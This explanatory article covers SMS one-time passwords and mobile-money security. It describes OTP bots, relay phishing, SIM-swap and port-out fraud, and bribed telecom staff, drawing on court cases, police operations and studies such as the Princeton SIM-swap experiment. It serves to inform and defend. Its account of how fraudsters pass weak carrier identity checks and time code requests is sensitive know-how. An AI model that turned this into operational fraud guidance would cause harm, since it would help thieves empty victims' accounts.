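# SMS One-Time Passwords, SIM Swaps and AI-Run Phone Fraud in Mobile Money

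## How text-message codes and mobile-money accounts work

An SMS one-time password, or SMS code, is a short number that a bank, app or payment service texts to a customer to confirm a login or payment. It works once and expires after a few minutes. Companies use it mostly as a second factor, a proof of identity they ask for in addition to a password or PIN. Mobile operators, alone or with a partner, run mobile-money accounts, which people can use without a bank account. These accounts also depend on the customer's phone number, which serves as the account number.

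Criminals target both text-message codes and mobile-money accounts. They persuade people to read codes out over the phone, get an operator to move a victim's number to another SIM card, or read texts inside the telephone network. Software that can hold an open-ended conversation by phone or chat now gives them a way to persuade victims without hiring people to do it. This matters most where a phone number gives access to the only account a person has.

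*A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (2026), a reference work on login methods, attributes the popularity of texted codes to the fact that nearly everyone has a phone, registering takes little effort, and users have long been familiar with the routine. In India, nearly every digital payment requires two authentication factors. The Reserve Bank of India (2025) noted, when it issued new rules on payment authentication, that it had never required text messages but the payments industry had settled on SMS codes.

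### From request to entry

When a customer logs in to her bank's website from a laptop, she types her password, and the bank's server checks it, generates a random code and starts a timer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes technical rules for this step, which many organisations outside the US government also use. Under NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the code must have at least six digits and come from an approved random generator. The bank must accept it only once, and the customer must complete the login within 10 minutes.

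A six-digit code has a million possible values. Someone with five guesses at one code has a 1-in-200,000 chance of getting it right, but someone with unlimited guesses would eventually succeed, so NIST also requires a limit on consecutive wrong entries. Sending a new code must not reset the count, or an attacker could get more guesses by requesting new codes.

Some developers fail to make their codes random enough. *Fine with "1234"?* (2021) describes a tool that triggered the login function of Android apps, collected the codes they sent and tested how random they were. Of 6,431 apps, 399 produced predictable codes, and 194 of those relied on the code alone, with no password or other check. This fault is serious, but developers can fix it because the number generator runs on their own servers. They have much less control over the code once it leaves the server.

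Banks usually text their customers through intermediaries, as Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, describes in *Business messaging* (2025). The bank contracts with a messaging service provider, a firm that sells bulk texting. That firm passes the text to an aggregator, which pools traffic from many senders and buys delivery from the mobile operators. Sometimes one company does both jobs, and sometimes a text goes through several aggregators before it reaches one with a connection to the right operator. In May 2024, 32 aggregators had a direct connection to at least one British mobile network. Only the operator that serves the recipient can deliver the text.

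People in the UK received more than 20 billion business texts in 2023/24, including login codes, appointment reminders and parcel notices. In December 2020, the four large British operators charged an average of 1.6 pence per text for final delivery. Savings of a fraction of a penny per text add up at this volume, so an aggregator may send a text to one operator through another when that is cheaper.

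The trade calls this "lowest cost routing". Any middleman on the route can see everything that passes through, according to *Two Factor Insecurity*, an investigation by the journalism group Lighthouse Reports. The journalists obtained almost 100 million data packets from a source in the phone industry and found millions of security codes and logins in the traffic of a single Swiss company. This is good evidence that codes were exposed, but it does not show that anyone at the company used them, and an expired code is useless. Companies almost never send their codes directly, as Bloomberg Law's *Two-Factor Authentication Codes Take Insecure Path to Users* (2025) reported. Ofcom has since acknowledged that the chain can be complex enough to help scammers. Its *Combatting mobile messaging scams* (2026) places new duties on operators and aggregators from July 2027, but these aim to keep out fraudulent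 senders and have little to do with who can read a genuine code in transit.

At the end of the chain, the customer's operator looks up where her SIM card is currently connected and delivers the text to whatever phone the card is in. She copies the digits into the login page. If they match the code the bank's server generated and the code has not expired, the server lets her in.

### What a correct code proves

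A correct code proves only that whoever is at the login page has learned what the text contained. NIST classifies the method as "something you have", meaning that the code establishes control of a particular device, and the bank then infers that the device's owner is the one logging in. This assumes that whoever receives the text holds the customer's phone.

That assumption treats the phone, the SIM card, the phone number and the person who owns the money as one thing. The SIM card is a chip in the phone, either removable or built in, that holds the identity by which the operator recognises a subscriber. The phone number is an entry in the operator's records that points to one SIM card. The operator needs to be able to change that entry because people who lose their phones want to keep their numbers.

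A customer, phone, SIM card and number do not always stay together, even when no crime is involved. Families share phones, and NIST advises services to let several customers register the same one. A phone left on a table may show an incoming code to anyone who glances at it, so NIST recommends that phones hide codes while locked. Someone can move a SIM card to another handset in a minute. Customers can keep their number on a new SIM card after losing the old one, or when they change operator.

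The bank cannot tell whether the customer typed the six-digit code herself, her son typed it, or a stranger typed it after she read it out. NIST therefore recommends that services check for warning signs, such as a recent SIM change or number transfer, before they text a code, and it classifies codes sent over the telephone network as restricted. It also states that the method is not phishing-resistant, because the owner can give a texted code to an impostor, which is not possible with a passkey, a login method that has nothing to read out.

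### An account that lives on a phone number

A market trader with a basic phone and no bank account can open a mobile-money account through an agent, often a shopkeeper who does this alongside other business. She shows identification for the provider's "know your customer" (KYC) checks, the provider opens an account under her phone number, and she chooses a PIN. To deposit money, she gives the agent cash, and he transfers the same amount of electronic money from his own balance to hers. The provider typically keeps a matching sum in a bank so that customers can recover their money if the provider fails.

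To pay a supplier in another town, she dials a short code and a text menu appears. The menu uses USSD, which opens a live session between the phone and the operator's computers and works on the simplest handsets without an internet connection. She chooses to send money, enters the supplier's phone number and the amount, and confirms with her PIN. The supplier's balance goes up, and he can spend the money from his own phone or withdraw it as cash from a nearby agent. Smartphone users can do the same in an app. Kenya's M-PESA, the best-known service, started in 2007 with a menu built into the SIM card. TechCabal's *The telecom that built a “bank” by accident* (2025) describes M-PESA as the main way most Kenyans now move, borrow and store money.

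The most complete figures come from the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. Storchi (2026), in *The State of the Industry Report on Mobile Money 2026*, counted 2.3 billion registered accounts in 2025. Customers had used 593 million of them in the preceding month. The accounts handled 125 billion transactions worth $2.1 trillion, an average of $16.9 per transaction. Sub-Saharan Africa accounted for $1.4 trillion of that value, South Asia for $304 billion, and East Asia and the Pacific for $277 billion. About 11 million agents were active every month.

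These numbers come from a survey of providers, with estimates added. They count accounts, so a person with wallets at two operators appears twice. The $2.1 trillion includes cash deposits and withdrawals as well as payments, so the same ten dollars can be counted when a trader deposits it, when she sends it to a supplier, and when the supplier withdraws it. Monthly active accounts are a better guide to how many people would notice if their wallet were emptied. Mobile money is clearly growing. In Ghana alone, the central bank counted 27.1 million active accounts in October 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Ghanaian mobile money transactions reach GHS 5 trillion*.

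Many mobile-money customers have no other formal account to fall back on. This was true of almost 190 million adults in low- and middle-income countries in 2024, according to Storchi, who draws on World Bank survey data.

A mobile-money customer's phone number can be linked to loans, savings, bank transfers and payment cards as well as a wallet balance. Among the providers in Storchi's survey that offer credit, 79% make loans of up to $20 and 39% allow overdrafts. In Kenya, 32% of adults borrowed from a mobile-money provider in 2024, and half of all adults in Kenya and in Uganda saved through mobile money. Customers moved $167 billion from bank accounts into wallets in 2025 and $163 billion the other way, both up by more than a third from the year before. Some wallets now come with a virtual payment card: MTN's service in Uganda and Airtel's in Africa both launched one with Mastercard in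 early 2025. A thief who takes over such a number may therefore be able to borrow in the owner's name. GSMA's *Fraud and Scams* (2025) lists unauthorised loans among the harms to victims.

### The PIN, and where the code comes in

The trader's payment to her supplier involved no SMS code. When she opened the USSD menu, the operator already knew which SIM card she was using, so texting a code to that card would have given it no new information. The SIM card, something she has, and the PIN, something she knows, secured her payment. A fraudster would need both a SIM card with her number and her PIN to send her money through the menu.

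Mobile-money accounts rely heavily on a short PIN. Wallet PINs commonly have four or five digits, whereas NIST requires at least eight characters for a password that a service checks centrally alongside a second factor. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, and fewer in practice if people choose birthdays. It protects the account only if the provider blocks the wallet after a few wrong entries and the customer keeps the PIN secret.

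SMS codes come in around the edges of this arrangement, and practice differs from one provider to the next.

One use of text-message codes is to link a provider's smartphone app to a customer's number. When the customer installs the app, the provider commonly texts a code to the number and checks that the same code is entered in the app. The app may then work over any internet connection, so whoever entered the code and knows the PIN can use the wallet from a phone that does not contain the SIM card.

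Resetting a forgotten PIN is the most delicate case. A provider may ask the customer to bring her identity document to a shop, ask her questions by phone, or text a code or temporary PIN to her number. The Reserve Bank of India's rules, which govern payments in India only, require that the compromise of one factor not affect the reliability of the other. A reset that requires only control of the phone number does not meet this standard, because anyone who takes over the number can also get a new PIN. The wallet is then only as safe as the operator's procedure for replacing SIM cards.

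Banks also send their own codes. A bank may text one when a customer links her account to a mobile-money wallet or approves a transfer between the two, and card issuers often send one to confirm an online payment. The wallet provider's precautions do not help much in these cases, because the bank is relying on a phone number that someone else manages.

Everyday wallet payments vastly outnumber app enrolments and PIN resets, which a customer may go through once in the life of a phone. But enrolments and resets decide who controls all the payments that follow, so a single lost code can cost more than the one transaction it was meant to confirm. It can go astray at three points:

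- Its owner can give it away, typically to a caller or correspondent who poses as the bank, the operator or an agent.
- The operator can send it to the wrong SIM card. In a SIM swap, the fraudster gets the operator to move the victim's number to a card he controls, often, as GSMA describes it, by claiming to have lost the phone. In port-out fraud he has the number transferred to a different operator.
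- Someone can read it on the way, either at one of the companies that pass it along or by abusing SS7 (Signalling System No. 7), the older set of protocols by which telephone networks route calls and texts to one another.

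## Tricking the owner into giving up the code

A thief who wants to open a market trader's wallet on his own phone needs the code her provider texts to her, and the simplest way to get it is to ask. She can read six digits aloud in a few seconds, and she can give away her PIN just as easily. KrebsOnSecurity (2021), the blog of security journalist Brian Krebs, described a criminal service that fraudsters could use to get a victim's card PIN and one-time code in a single call.

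The PIN doesn't work on the USSD menu without the owner's SIM card, so a thief is better off targeting the app enrolments, PIN resets and card payments that rely on a texted code.

### Why the time limit helps so little

A time limit keeps a thief from using an old code, but it does little against one who triggers a new code himself. In a typical fraud, he already has the victim's password and phones her before using it. While she is on the line, he enters the password on the bank's real site, and the bank texts her a code. Under NIST's rules the code can stay valid for up to ten minutes, and he needs only a few seconds to get it from her. Even a one-minute limit would leave him enough time, and it would keep out customers whose texts arrive late.

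One reader of Krebs's article suggested in the comments that such a narrow window must make the fraud fail most of the time. Krebs replied with the case of a security professional who grew suspicious of a caller, put the caller on hold and rang his bank to ask whether it was already on the phone with him. The bank's staff said yes, because the fraudsters had phoned the bank and were impersonating him. Reassured, he went back to the first call and gave the code, which the fraudsters passed to the bank while it was still valid.

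### Callers, fake websites and bots

A human caller can improvise. He can ask for the customer's son if she says her son looks after the account, and he can sound worried for her if she hesitates. But he can talk to only one person at a time, in a language he speaks well. Good callers are scarce enough that criminals now sell their skill as a service, according to *Phishing kits adapt to the script of callers* (2026) by Okta, a company that makes login software.

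In relay phishing, the fraudster gets the code through a fake website, without having to talk to the customer. He sends out links to a copy of a bank's login page. The customer types in her password and then her code, and the site immediately passes both to someone who enters them on the real page. TrendAI, a security company that helped police investigate a service called Tycoon 2FA, reported that the service's operators rented out such copies to other criminals, who spread the links by email, text and WhatsApp. Police tend to go after the suppliers, since one supplier may equip many gangs. The Belgian Federal Police's *Crime as a service* reports that a man suspected of selling phishing panels, the control screens for such sites, was arrested with Europol's help. The Australian Federal Police's *Global sting sees Australian offenders arrested for cybercrime and phishing attacks* reports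 that officers in several countries carried out 70 searches and arrested 37 people over another service, LabHost.

Fraudsters also combine phone calls with fake login pages. In attacks that Okta analyzed, the caller persuades the victim to open one of these pages, then controls what it displays so that it matches what he is telling her. When the real site asks for a code, the fake one does too, and when the real site sends an approval request to her phone, the fake one displays a notice to expect it. Okta found the method used mainly against Google, Microsoft and Okta accounts and cryptocurrency services, so its findings show what a skilled caller can do, but not how often mobile money customers face such attacks. Okta has a commercial interest in recommending passkeys and its own equivalent product, but NIST agrees that codes do not resist phishing.

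An OTP bot phones the victim, plays a prepared message about suspicious activity on her account, asks her to key in the code and forwards the digits to the fraudster who ordered the call. The fraudster doesn't need the right accent, patience or nerve, but he must already have the victim's login details, as Krebs pointed out. Unlike an AI voice agent, the bot cannot depart from its script, so it cannot give sensible answers to the victim's questions.

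Nobody has good figures on how often these calls succeed. Krebs reported that users of one bot, SMSRanger, claimed a success rate of about 80%, according to Intel 471, a firm that monitors criminal forums. That rate covers only calls that the victim answered and where the fraudster had accurate, up-to-date information about her. It also comes from satisfied customers' testimonials, which help to sell the bot.

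### OTP Agency

Callum Picari, from Hornchurch in Essex, owned and developed OTP Agency, the first of these services to attract wide attention. Investment International's *Trio sentenced for circumventing banking anti fraud checks* reproduces a statement on the case from the National Crime Agency (NCA), Britain's police body for serious and organised crime. The NCA's count of calls starts in September 2019. KrebsOnSecurity dates the launch to that November, but Picari was already advertising in October on Telegram, a messaging app, where he promised buyers a profit within minutes.

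Two younger men promoted the site with him. One of them also provided technical support, in return for unlimited use of the service for his own frauds. All three were 19 or younger when police arrested them.

Subscribers paid £30 a week for the basic automated calls, or £380 a month for a package that let them write their own messages. Officers recovered scripts for impersonating the telecoms companies BT, Sky and Virgin Media, the tax authority HMRC, and Visa and Mastercard. The basic package targeted banks such as HSBC, Monzo and Lloyds, and the more expensive one targeted card verification pages, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Plead Guilty to Running MFA Bypass Site*. The NCA told the magazine that nobody had compromised Visa's or Mastercard's systems. The fraudsters got genuine codes from the cardholders instead.

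NCA investigators began looking at the site in June 2020. Krebs wrote about it in February 2021, and within hours it went offline. Picari messaged a partner that they were in serious trouble and deleted the Telegram group, which had more than 2,200 members. Police had arrested all three by March 2021. Prosecutors charged them in January 2023, and the last of them pleaded guilty in August 2024. On 27 January 2025, a judge at Snaresbrook Crown Court sentenced Picari to two years and eight months in prison. The other two received 12-month community orders with unpaid work. The authorities have started proceedings to confiscate Picari's gains.

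The NCA believes the site's users made more than 65,000 calls to over 12,500 people, or about five per person. 5KBW's *Cyber criminals sentenced at Snaresbrook* (2025), a note from the prosecuting barrister's chambers, gives a similar total of over 66,000 calls, made by more than 3,000 fraudsters. But it dates those calls between March and October 2021, when the site was already shut by the NCA's account. The NCA's dates fit better with everything else on record.

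The NCA does not know how much the gang earned and gives a range of £90,000 to £7.9 million. The lower figure assumes that each of 3,000 subscribers bought one week of the basic package. The higher one works out at nearly seven payments of £380 from every subscriber, or about £120 for each call the site made. That is hard to believe of customers who averaged 22 calls each, so the true figure is probably far lower. Both figures estimate subscription fees, not victims' losses.

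### JokerOTP

The market lost its best-known supplier, but by September 2021 Intel 471 had identified several replacements, all operating through Telegram. Only the police case against JokerOTP, a later service, includes an estimate of victims' losses.

Cleveland Police, in north-east England, spent three years investigating JokerOTP, and Dutch police joined them in 2024. On 22 April 2025 the British force arrested a 24-year-old man in Middlesbrough, and Dutch officers arrested a 30-year-old in North Brabant. According to Hackread's *JokerOTP Dismantled After 28,000 Phishing Attacks, 2 Arrested*, Cleveland Police said criminals had used the tool more than 28,000 times in at least 13 countries over two years. The force put the losses at £7.5 million.

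Reports of the announcement don't explain how that estimate was made. It works out at about £270 per use, but not every use produced a new victim. Some people never pick up, some hang up, and OTP Agency's records suggest that fraudsters ring the same person several times. Those who did hand over a code must therefore have lost a good deal more than £270 on average. The Record's *Dutch police arrest 21-year-old for alleged involvement in JokerOTP password stealer* gives the total as at least $10 million, which turns a police estimate into a minimum.

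Along with calls, JokerOTP's operators offered realistic copies of institutions' login pages, according to Stahie (2025) in *Massive Phishing-as-a-service Operation Taken Down in Joint Operation in Europe*. A fraudster could therefore collect a password through the fake page and the matching code by phone, which removed the main obstacle for buyers who had no stolen passwords.

In February 2026, Dutch police arrested a 21-year-old from Dordrecht whom they suspect of selling the bot on Telegram. They describe him as the third suspect, after a developer arrested in April 2025 and a co-developer arrested that August. In the British account, police arrested two men on the same day in April, so the two forces may be counting different people. The Dutch police have also identified dozens of buyers in the Netherlands and expect prosecutions, according to Help Net Security's *Police arrests distributor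 of JokerOTP password-stealing bot*. Pursuing buyers may matter more than another arrest at the top, because a new seller can set up quickly, as happened in the years after OTP Agency, while customers who fear prosecution may not come back.

### Why "never share this code" fails

After the April arrests, Cleveland Police advised the public never to share a code, even with someone who seems to be from a legitimate company. Authorities elsewhere often repeat this advice. In November 2026, Indonesia's financial regulator and the cryptocurrency exchange Upbit warned that they never ask customers for a code (Mubyarsah, 2026, *Awas, Penipu Menyamar Jadi Customer Service!*).

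The advice is sound, and anyone who followed it every time would be safe from callers and bots, but it is harder to follow than it looks. Anouk Bonekamp, who leads the Dutch cybercrime team on the JokerOTP case, told reporters that victims think they are protecting themselves when they enter the code. A customer who has just been told that thieves are in her account believes the caller is from the bank's fraud department. She enters the code to keep the thieves out, and it may not occur to her that she is sharing it. The bank's text makes the story more believable because it arrives just as the caller said it would. By the time she reads the warning beside the code, she already trusts the caller.

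The warning is even less effective against a fake website, because the customer believes she is on her bank's own page, where the bank has taught her to type the code.

Better wording in the message that delivers a code can make people less likely to give the code away. In *Mind Your SMSes* (2017), Siadati, Nguyen and colleagues tested texts that tried to get people to forward a verification code. The trick worked on half of those whose code had come in Google's standard message, and on 8% of those whose code had come in the best of the researchers' rewritten versions. The impostor in this experiment only sent a text, though, and the effect would probably be smaller against a caller who can argue and hurry the victim.

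Training looks less promising. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation over eight months. They randomly assigned staff to different kinds of training or none. Trained staff had a failure rate only 1.7% lower than untrained staff. The study tested emails rather than phone calls, but bank customers who get a line of advice in a text message are unlikely to learn more than employees who got a lesson.

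Other trials try to interrupt the call in progress. In 2025 Google piloted an Android warning in Britain that appears when someone opens a participating banking app while sharing her screen during a call with an unknown number. It imposes a 30-second pause and offers a button to end the call. Google reported that thousands of people had used it to hang up, but the figure has no comparison group. An OTP bot would not set off the warning because it does not need the victim to share her screen. Okta reported that some banks and cryptocurrency exchanges are also trying live caller checks, in which a customer opens her app to see whether she is really speaking to a member of staff. Such a check would have given the security professional in Krebs's example a more accurate answer than his bank did, if the bank had tied it to that particular call.

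All of this assumes a smartphone. A wallet customer with a basic handset has only the text itself and whatever advice she remembers. The most useful advice for her is probably Krebs's, which is to hang up on any call she did not start and then ring the company herself. It works better than "never share" because she can apply it at the start of the conversation, without judging whether the caller is honest. But it requires her to be rude to someone who may be from the bank, and banks make it harder to follow by phoning customers and asking them to prove who they are.

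### Codes tied to a payment

Another defence is to make a stolen code less useful. Since 2019, European Union rules have required banks to show customers the amount and payee when they approve an online payment, and to issue a code that works only for that amount and payee.

A customer on a relay site may think she is paying a €2 parcel fee. If her bank texts her an ordinary six-digit code, she types it in and the thief uses it to approve whatever he likes. If the code is tied to the payment, the text shows €900 going to a name she has never seen. She can compare this with what she meant to pay, which is much more useful than a general warning to be careful. The case for these codes is strong for shopping and transfers, where people know roughly what they meant to pay and to whom.

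Including the payee and amount in the text offers weaker protection against a caller who claims to be stopping a theft. He can tell the account owner in advance that the text will show €900 leaving her account, and that the code will cancel the payment. When the text arrives, the accurate details make his story more believable. There is little direct evidence on this point. The 2017 experiment supports the general idea that the content of the text changes what people do, but it tested login codes and did not include a payee or an amount.

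When a customer logs in, resets her PIN or enrols a new phone, there is no payee for the text to name, and the codes for these actions matter most for mobile-money customers. The provider can still say in the text what the code will do, so that a customer whose caller has promised to protect her wallet reads that the code will open it on another phone. Some customers will believe the caller anyway, because he can explain away any warning that arrives while he is still talking to them.

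## SIM swaps: deceiving or bribing the people who replace SIM cards

A fraudster who takes over the market trader's phone number receives her codes on his own phone, so he does not have to talk to her. He has to get her operator to move the number to a new SIM card, which its staff do every day for honest customers.

People need replacement SIM cards when they lose their phones or buy handsets that take a different card size, according to Fierce Wireless' *Researchers identify 5 prepaid carriers as vulnerable to SIM swap fraud*. An operator that refused to replace a stolen card would lock a mobile-money customer out of her savings. A long delay would also hurt her, since a trader who cannot reach her balance for a week may be unable to restock her stall.

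Honest requests also seem to far outnumber fraudulent ones. Safaricom, the Kenyan operator that runs M-PESA, has said that 40 in every 750,000 transactions are malicious SIM swaps, according to allAfrica's *Safaricom SIM Swap Fraud Investigations Up 327pc* (2025). If those transactions were SIM replacements, an employee who handled 20 a day would meet a thief about once every three years. His other customers would be people who are upset about a lost phone and cannot remember a password, and thieves pretend to be in the same situation.

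### What happens to the two phones

*An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (Lee, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020) describes how a legitimate SIM swap works in the United States. The customer gets a new, inactive card and gives its serial number to an operator employee, who links the card to her phone number. Service then moves from the old card to the new one, typically within two hours and often immediately.

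The old phone still switches on and keeps its photos and contacts, but it can no longer make ordinary calls or receive texts. Its owner may take a while to notice, because a smartphone at home stays online through Wi-Fi, as PhoneArena observed, and on a basic handset a missing signal looks like any other network failure.

An owner who lives abroad is even less likely to fix the problem quickly. A Kenyan woman went to the United States to look for work in January 2019 and kept her Safaricom line active so she could still use M-Pesa. On 24 May 2024 her phone service and M-Pesa account both stopped working. She lost Sh450,500 (about $3,500), according to allAfrica's *Man Arrested Over Sh450,500 SIM-Swap Fraud Targeting M-Pesa Account* (2026). Detectives arrested a suspect two years later.

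After the swap, the thief's phone receives all the customer's calls and texts, but not her earlier messages. When he opens the wallet menu, the operator's system identifies his SIM card as hers. He still lacks her PIN, unless he tricked her into revealing it beforehand or the provider lets him reset it by text.

A thief can also make money from a stolen number without touching the wallet, so keeping the PIN secret does not prevent this kind of fraud. In Goma, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, thieves register stolen numbers afresh on WhatsApp or Telegram and ask the owners' friends for loans, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Weak enforcement measures exacerbate SIM swapping in the DRC*. One man's contacts received requests for as much as $10,000. Another victim's friend in Kenya avoided losing money only because he had none in his mobile-money app.

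In port-out fraud, the new operator asks the old one for the number, and the old one releases it after checking the customer's account details. Lee and colleagues found that the transfer could take several days in the United States. The thief's new card probably cannot open a wallet menu run by the old operator, but it does receive bank codes texted to the number, so port-outs are likely to threaten bank accounts more than wallets.

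Some phones use an eSIM, a built-in chip to which the operator sends the subscriber's details over the internet, so a thief doesn't have to visit a shop or collect a card. Cavaglieri's *Mobile networks must step up to prevent Sim-swap fraud*, a 2026 investigation for the British consumer group Which?, reported that most fraudsters now make their SIM-swap requests online.

### How the identity check fails

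Before moving a number to a new SIM card, the operator is supposed to check that the person asking is the customer. A fraudster can deceive the employee who makes this check, using stolen personal details and a plausible story. Sometimes he hardly needs a story, because the check is very weak or staff are willing to skip it. He can also bribe an employee. According to EPIC, an American privacy organisation, SIM swaps typically involve an employee who is either complicit or fooled.

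Deception and weak checks tend to go together, because an employee who can ask only poor questions is easy to fool. The clearest evidence on both comes from an experiment by Lee and colleagues at Princeton University.

The researchers invented ten identities and opened a prepaid account for each one with each of five American carriers: AT&T, T-Mobile, Verizon, Tracfone and US Mobile. They used each of the 50 accounts for at least a week to build a history of calls and texts. Between May and July 2019, research assistants called customer service, said their SIM card seemed faulty and asked to move the number to a new card they already had.

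The assistants played a deliberately weak attacker who knew little more than the customer's name and phone number. When an employee asked for information this attacker could not know, the assistant gave a wrong answer or claimed to have forgotten. None of them pushed to speak to a manager or disguised the number they were calling from. If the employee agreed to the change, the researchers put the new card into another phone and made test calls to confirm that service had moved.

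It moved in 39 cases out of 50.

| Carrier | Successful swaps out of 10 | What the employee accepted as proof |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 10 | Details of the last payment (8), recently dialled numbers (2) |
| T-Mobile | 10 | Recently dialled numbers (10) |
| Verizon | 10 | Recently dialled numbers (9), details of the last payment (1) |
| Tracfone | 6 | Nothing (6) |
| US Mobile | 3 | Nothing (3) |

Staff at AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon always asked first for the account's PIN or password, which was a better check than the questions that followed. When the assistants failed it, the employee moved on to an easier question, and one right answer was enough, however many wrong ones had come before. Having a strong PIN therefore made a customer no safer.

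The assistants got through by answering questions about recent calls and top-ups. Few strangers know these details, but an outsider can influence both, because carriers accepted payments towards an account from anyone and people can be lured into calling a particular number. Lee and colleagues judged this worse than the problem of stolen birthdays and addresses. A thief can make a payment himself, whereas he has to find out a birthday.

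Tracfone and US Mobile did not ask about payments or calls, and the assistants never answered any of their questions correctly. Staff still moved the number nine times. The companies' software evidently let employees make the change before the caller had passed any check.

Other employees gave away the answers. One at AT&T told a caller whether his guesses at a date were getting closer, and several at US Mobile read out parts of the customer's billing or email address. They thought they were helping a forgetful customer, and they could reveal the answers because they saw them on their screens.

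A real thief would usually know more than these assistants did and lie with more conviction, so the researchers regard their success rate as a minimum. This is fair for the carriers they tested. However, Jessica Rosenworcel, as acting chair of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), overgeneralized the result when she cited the study as finding that four out of five SIM-swap attempts in the United States succeed. The figure covers only the researchers' own calls, ten to each of five prepaid services. Ten calls per service are also too few to show that US Mobile was safer than Tracfone.

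Customers on monthly contracts may have had better protection. The researchers tested one such account at each of three carriers and saw signs of stronger checks, which they describe as very tentative. Prepaid plans made up 21% of American wireless connections at the time, about 77 million, and carriers often marketed them to people with low incomes. Most mobile-money customers also prepay, so the prepaid results are more relevant to them.

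The researchers reported their findings to the carriers in July 2019. That September they opened one more account with each carrier and asked for extra protection against SIM swaps, but none offered any. In January 2020 T-Mobile told them it had stopped using call records to identify customers. In November 2023 the FCC adopted rules that require carriers to check customers' identities more securely, and it cited the study more than 50 times.

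### Accounts that fall with the number

Lee and colleagues also examined how much a thief gains from a stolen number. They started with a public list of websites that offer a second factor, 361 of which could send the code by text. They were able to open accounts on 145 of these, and they went through each site's login and account-recovery pages as a customer would.

On 83 of the 145 sites, a thief who controlled the customer's phone number and had her password could get past the login settings that the site recommended or required. On 17 sites, customers could choose settings that let a thief log in with control of the phone number alone, because the site texted the login code and would also reset a forgotten password by text. Thirteen of the 17 recommended these settings or applied them by default.

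The researchers reported the flaw to the 17 companies in January 2020, and nine did not fix it. Ten more sites reset passwords by text, but the researchers could not open accounts there to test them further. Many of the sites they left out required identity documents or payment, so their sample probably includes few banks.

A wallet that texts a new PIN to whoever holds the number has the same fault as those 17 websites.

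### Three British customers

British fraudsters benefited from the same tolerance of wrong answers in 2025. In one of Cavaglieri's cases, thieves used online chat to contact Lebara, a mobile provider, about the account of a customer she calls Beth. On one attempt they did not know Beth's home address, and on another they said they had lost the phone and could not remember the password. On a third they gave the wrong last four digits for a number Beth often called, but Lebara still agreed to remove her email address from the account.

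Beth saw a message confirming a SIM swap she had not requested and asked an adviser about it. The adviser told her it was a glitch and to ignore it. The thieves got into two bank accounts and her PayPal account and spent about £3,500. She got the money back, but they kept trying to get into her accounts for nearly a month. Lebara would not discuss individual customers and told Which? that it follows industry-standard security practices.

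The warning text worked as intended and Beth reacted to it, but the adviser did not treat her as someone reporting a theft. The company should also have treated three failed attempts on one account as a warning sign, whether or not any one employee saw all of them.

Joanne, a Vodafone customer from Weybridge, received a similar message in late September 2025 and called the company straight away. It took her ten days to get her number back. Meanwhile, the thieves received the codes from her bank and her email provider, and she and her husband were temporarily locked out of both. Vodafone first told Which? that nothing indicated a ten-day delay, then confirmed it when pressed. Ofcom sets no deadline for returning a stolen number, on the grounds that every case is different. A mobile money customer whose wallet depends on her number could lose access to her money during such a delay.

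In the third case, early in 2026, the thieves first broke into Ian's email account. They collected the code that reset his Vodafone password, then asked by email for the authorisation code that a British customer needs to move a number to another operator. Around the same time, someone claiming to be from Vodafone's fraud department phoned him to ask whether he had requested a SIM swap. Cavaglieri thinks the caller probably wanted to keep the line busy until the transfer was complete. Ian lost £500 from his bank account, and the thieves bought more than £2,500 of Apple equipment through his PayPal account.

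By this account, Vodafone accepted access to a mailbox as proof of identity, so the SIM swap did not require deceiving its staff. The mailbox had no second authentication factor. Ofcom told Which? that networks consider a user's location before allowing a SIM swap by email.

Which? chose these cases to make a point, so they don't show how often British operators fail. But Cifas, a British fraud-prevention service, counted 38% more SIM swaps in 2025 than the year before, which suggests that the three customers were not isolated cases.

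### Where the personal details come from

Kenyan thieves often collect the information face to face. In September 2026, police arrested a woman who had allegedly posed as a health-insurance registration worker to gather people's details for SIM swaps (Kariuki, *How fake SHA registration was used to target mobile money users*). Safaricom has also said that in-person deception contributes most to the leading type of fraud against its customers.

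Asking to see an identity card is a stronger check than asking for a date of birth, but only if the card is genuine and belongs to the person showing it. Olage (2025) reported in *Mulot SIM-Swap Fraudsters Relocate Operations from Bomet and Narok to Major Cities* that in November 2025 Kenyan detectives seized more than 2,400 identity cards and over 3,000 SIM cards that they linked to scams. After repeated raids, gangs from Mulot, a farming town that had become notorious for SIM-swap fraud, spread to Nairobi, Mombasa and other cities, where they use stolen or forged identity numbers to register SIM cards.

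In Chepalungu, a nearby area, police found notebooks that listed victims' M-Pesa balances and loan limits. A thief with such a list knows whose number is worth stealing and how much he could borrow in the owner's name, besides taking the balance. Customers and some of the provider's staff can see these figures. Olage's report leaves open whether the gang got them by tricking customers or from someone working for the provider.

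### The employee who takes money

Better identity checks help an honest employee. If the caller cannot name the last payment or does not match the photo on the ID card, the employee has a reason to refuse the swap. Even an employee who has been badly fooled may become suspicious during the checks.

A bribed employee knows that the person asking for the replacement SIM is a thief, and he fakes the identity check. He can read the correct answers off his screen and record that he saw an identity card when nobody showed him one. The operator's records will then show a properly checked replacement, possibly with tidier paperwork than a merely careless colleague would leave. Longer lists of questions and more staff training have no effect on him. Only something he does not control can stop him, such as software that waits for the real customer to confirm the replacement.

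A bribed employee is easier to trace than a stranger on the phone, because the operator usually knows which employee made each change. If his SIM replacements keep leading to complaints, he will eventually stand out. This may limit how many swaps he can sell, but it does not protect the first few victims.

An insider can also supply an M-Pesa start key, the code a customer uses to activate an account and choose a PIN, which a SIM swap alone does not provide. TechCabal's *Safaricom fires 113 employees over fraud as internal cases rise* lists the unauthorised issue of start keys among the kinds of staff fraud that Safaricom recognises, along with SIM swaps and collusion with outsiders. An employee who can provide both a replacement card and a start key can give a thief a working wallet.

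### Safaricom's dismissals

Few operators publish anything about dishonest staff. Safaricom does every year, but Kenyan news outlets have disagreed about which period its best-known figure, 113 dismissals for fraud, covers. TechCabal reported it for 2024, up from 95 the year before. Tech-ish's *Safaricom Fires 113 Employees in Record Fraud Crackdown* (2025) reported it for the year ending March 2024, up 242% from 33 a year earlier.

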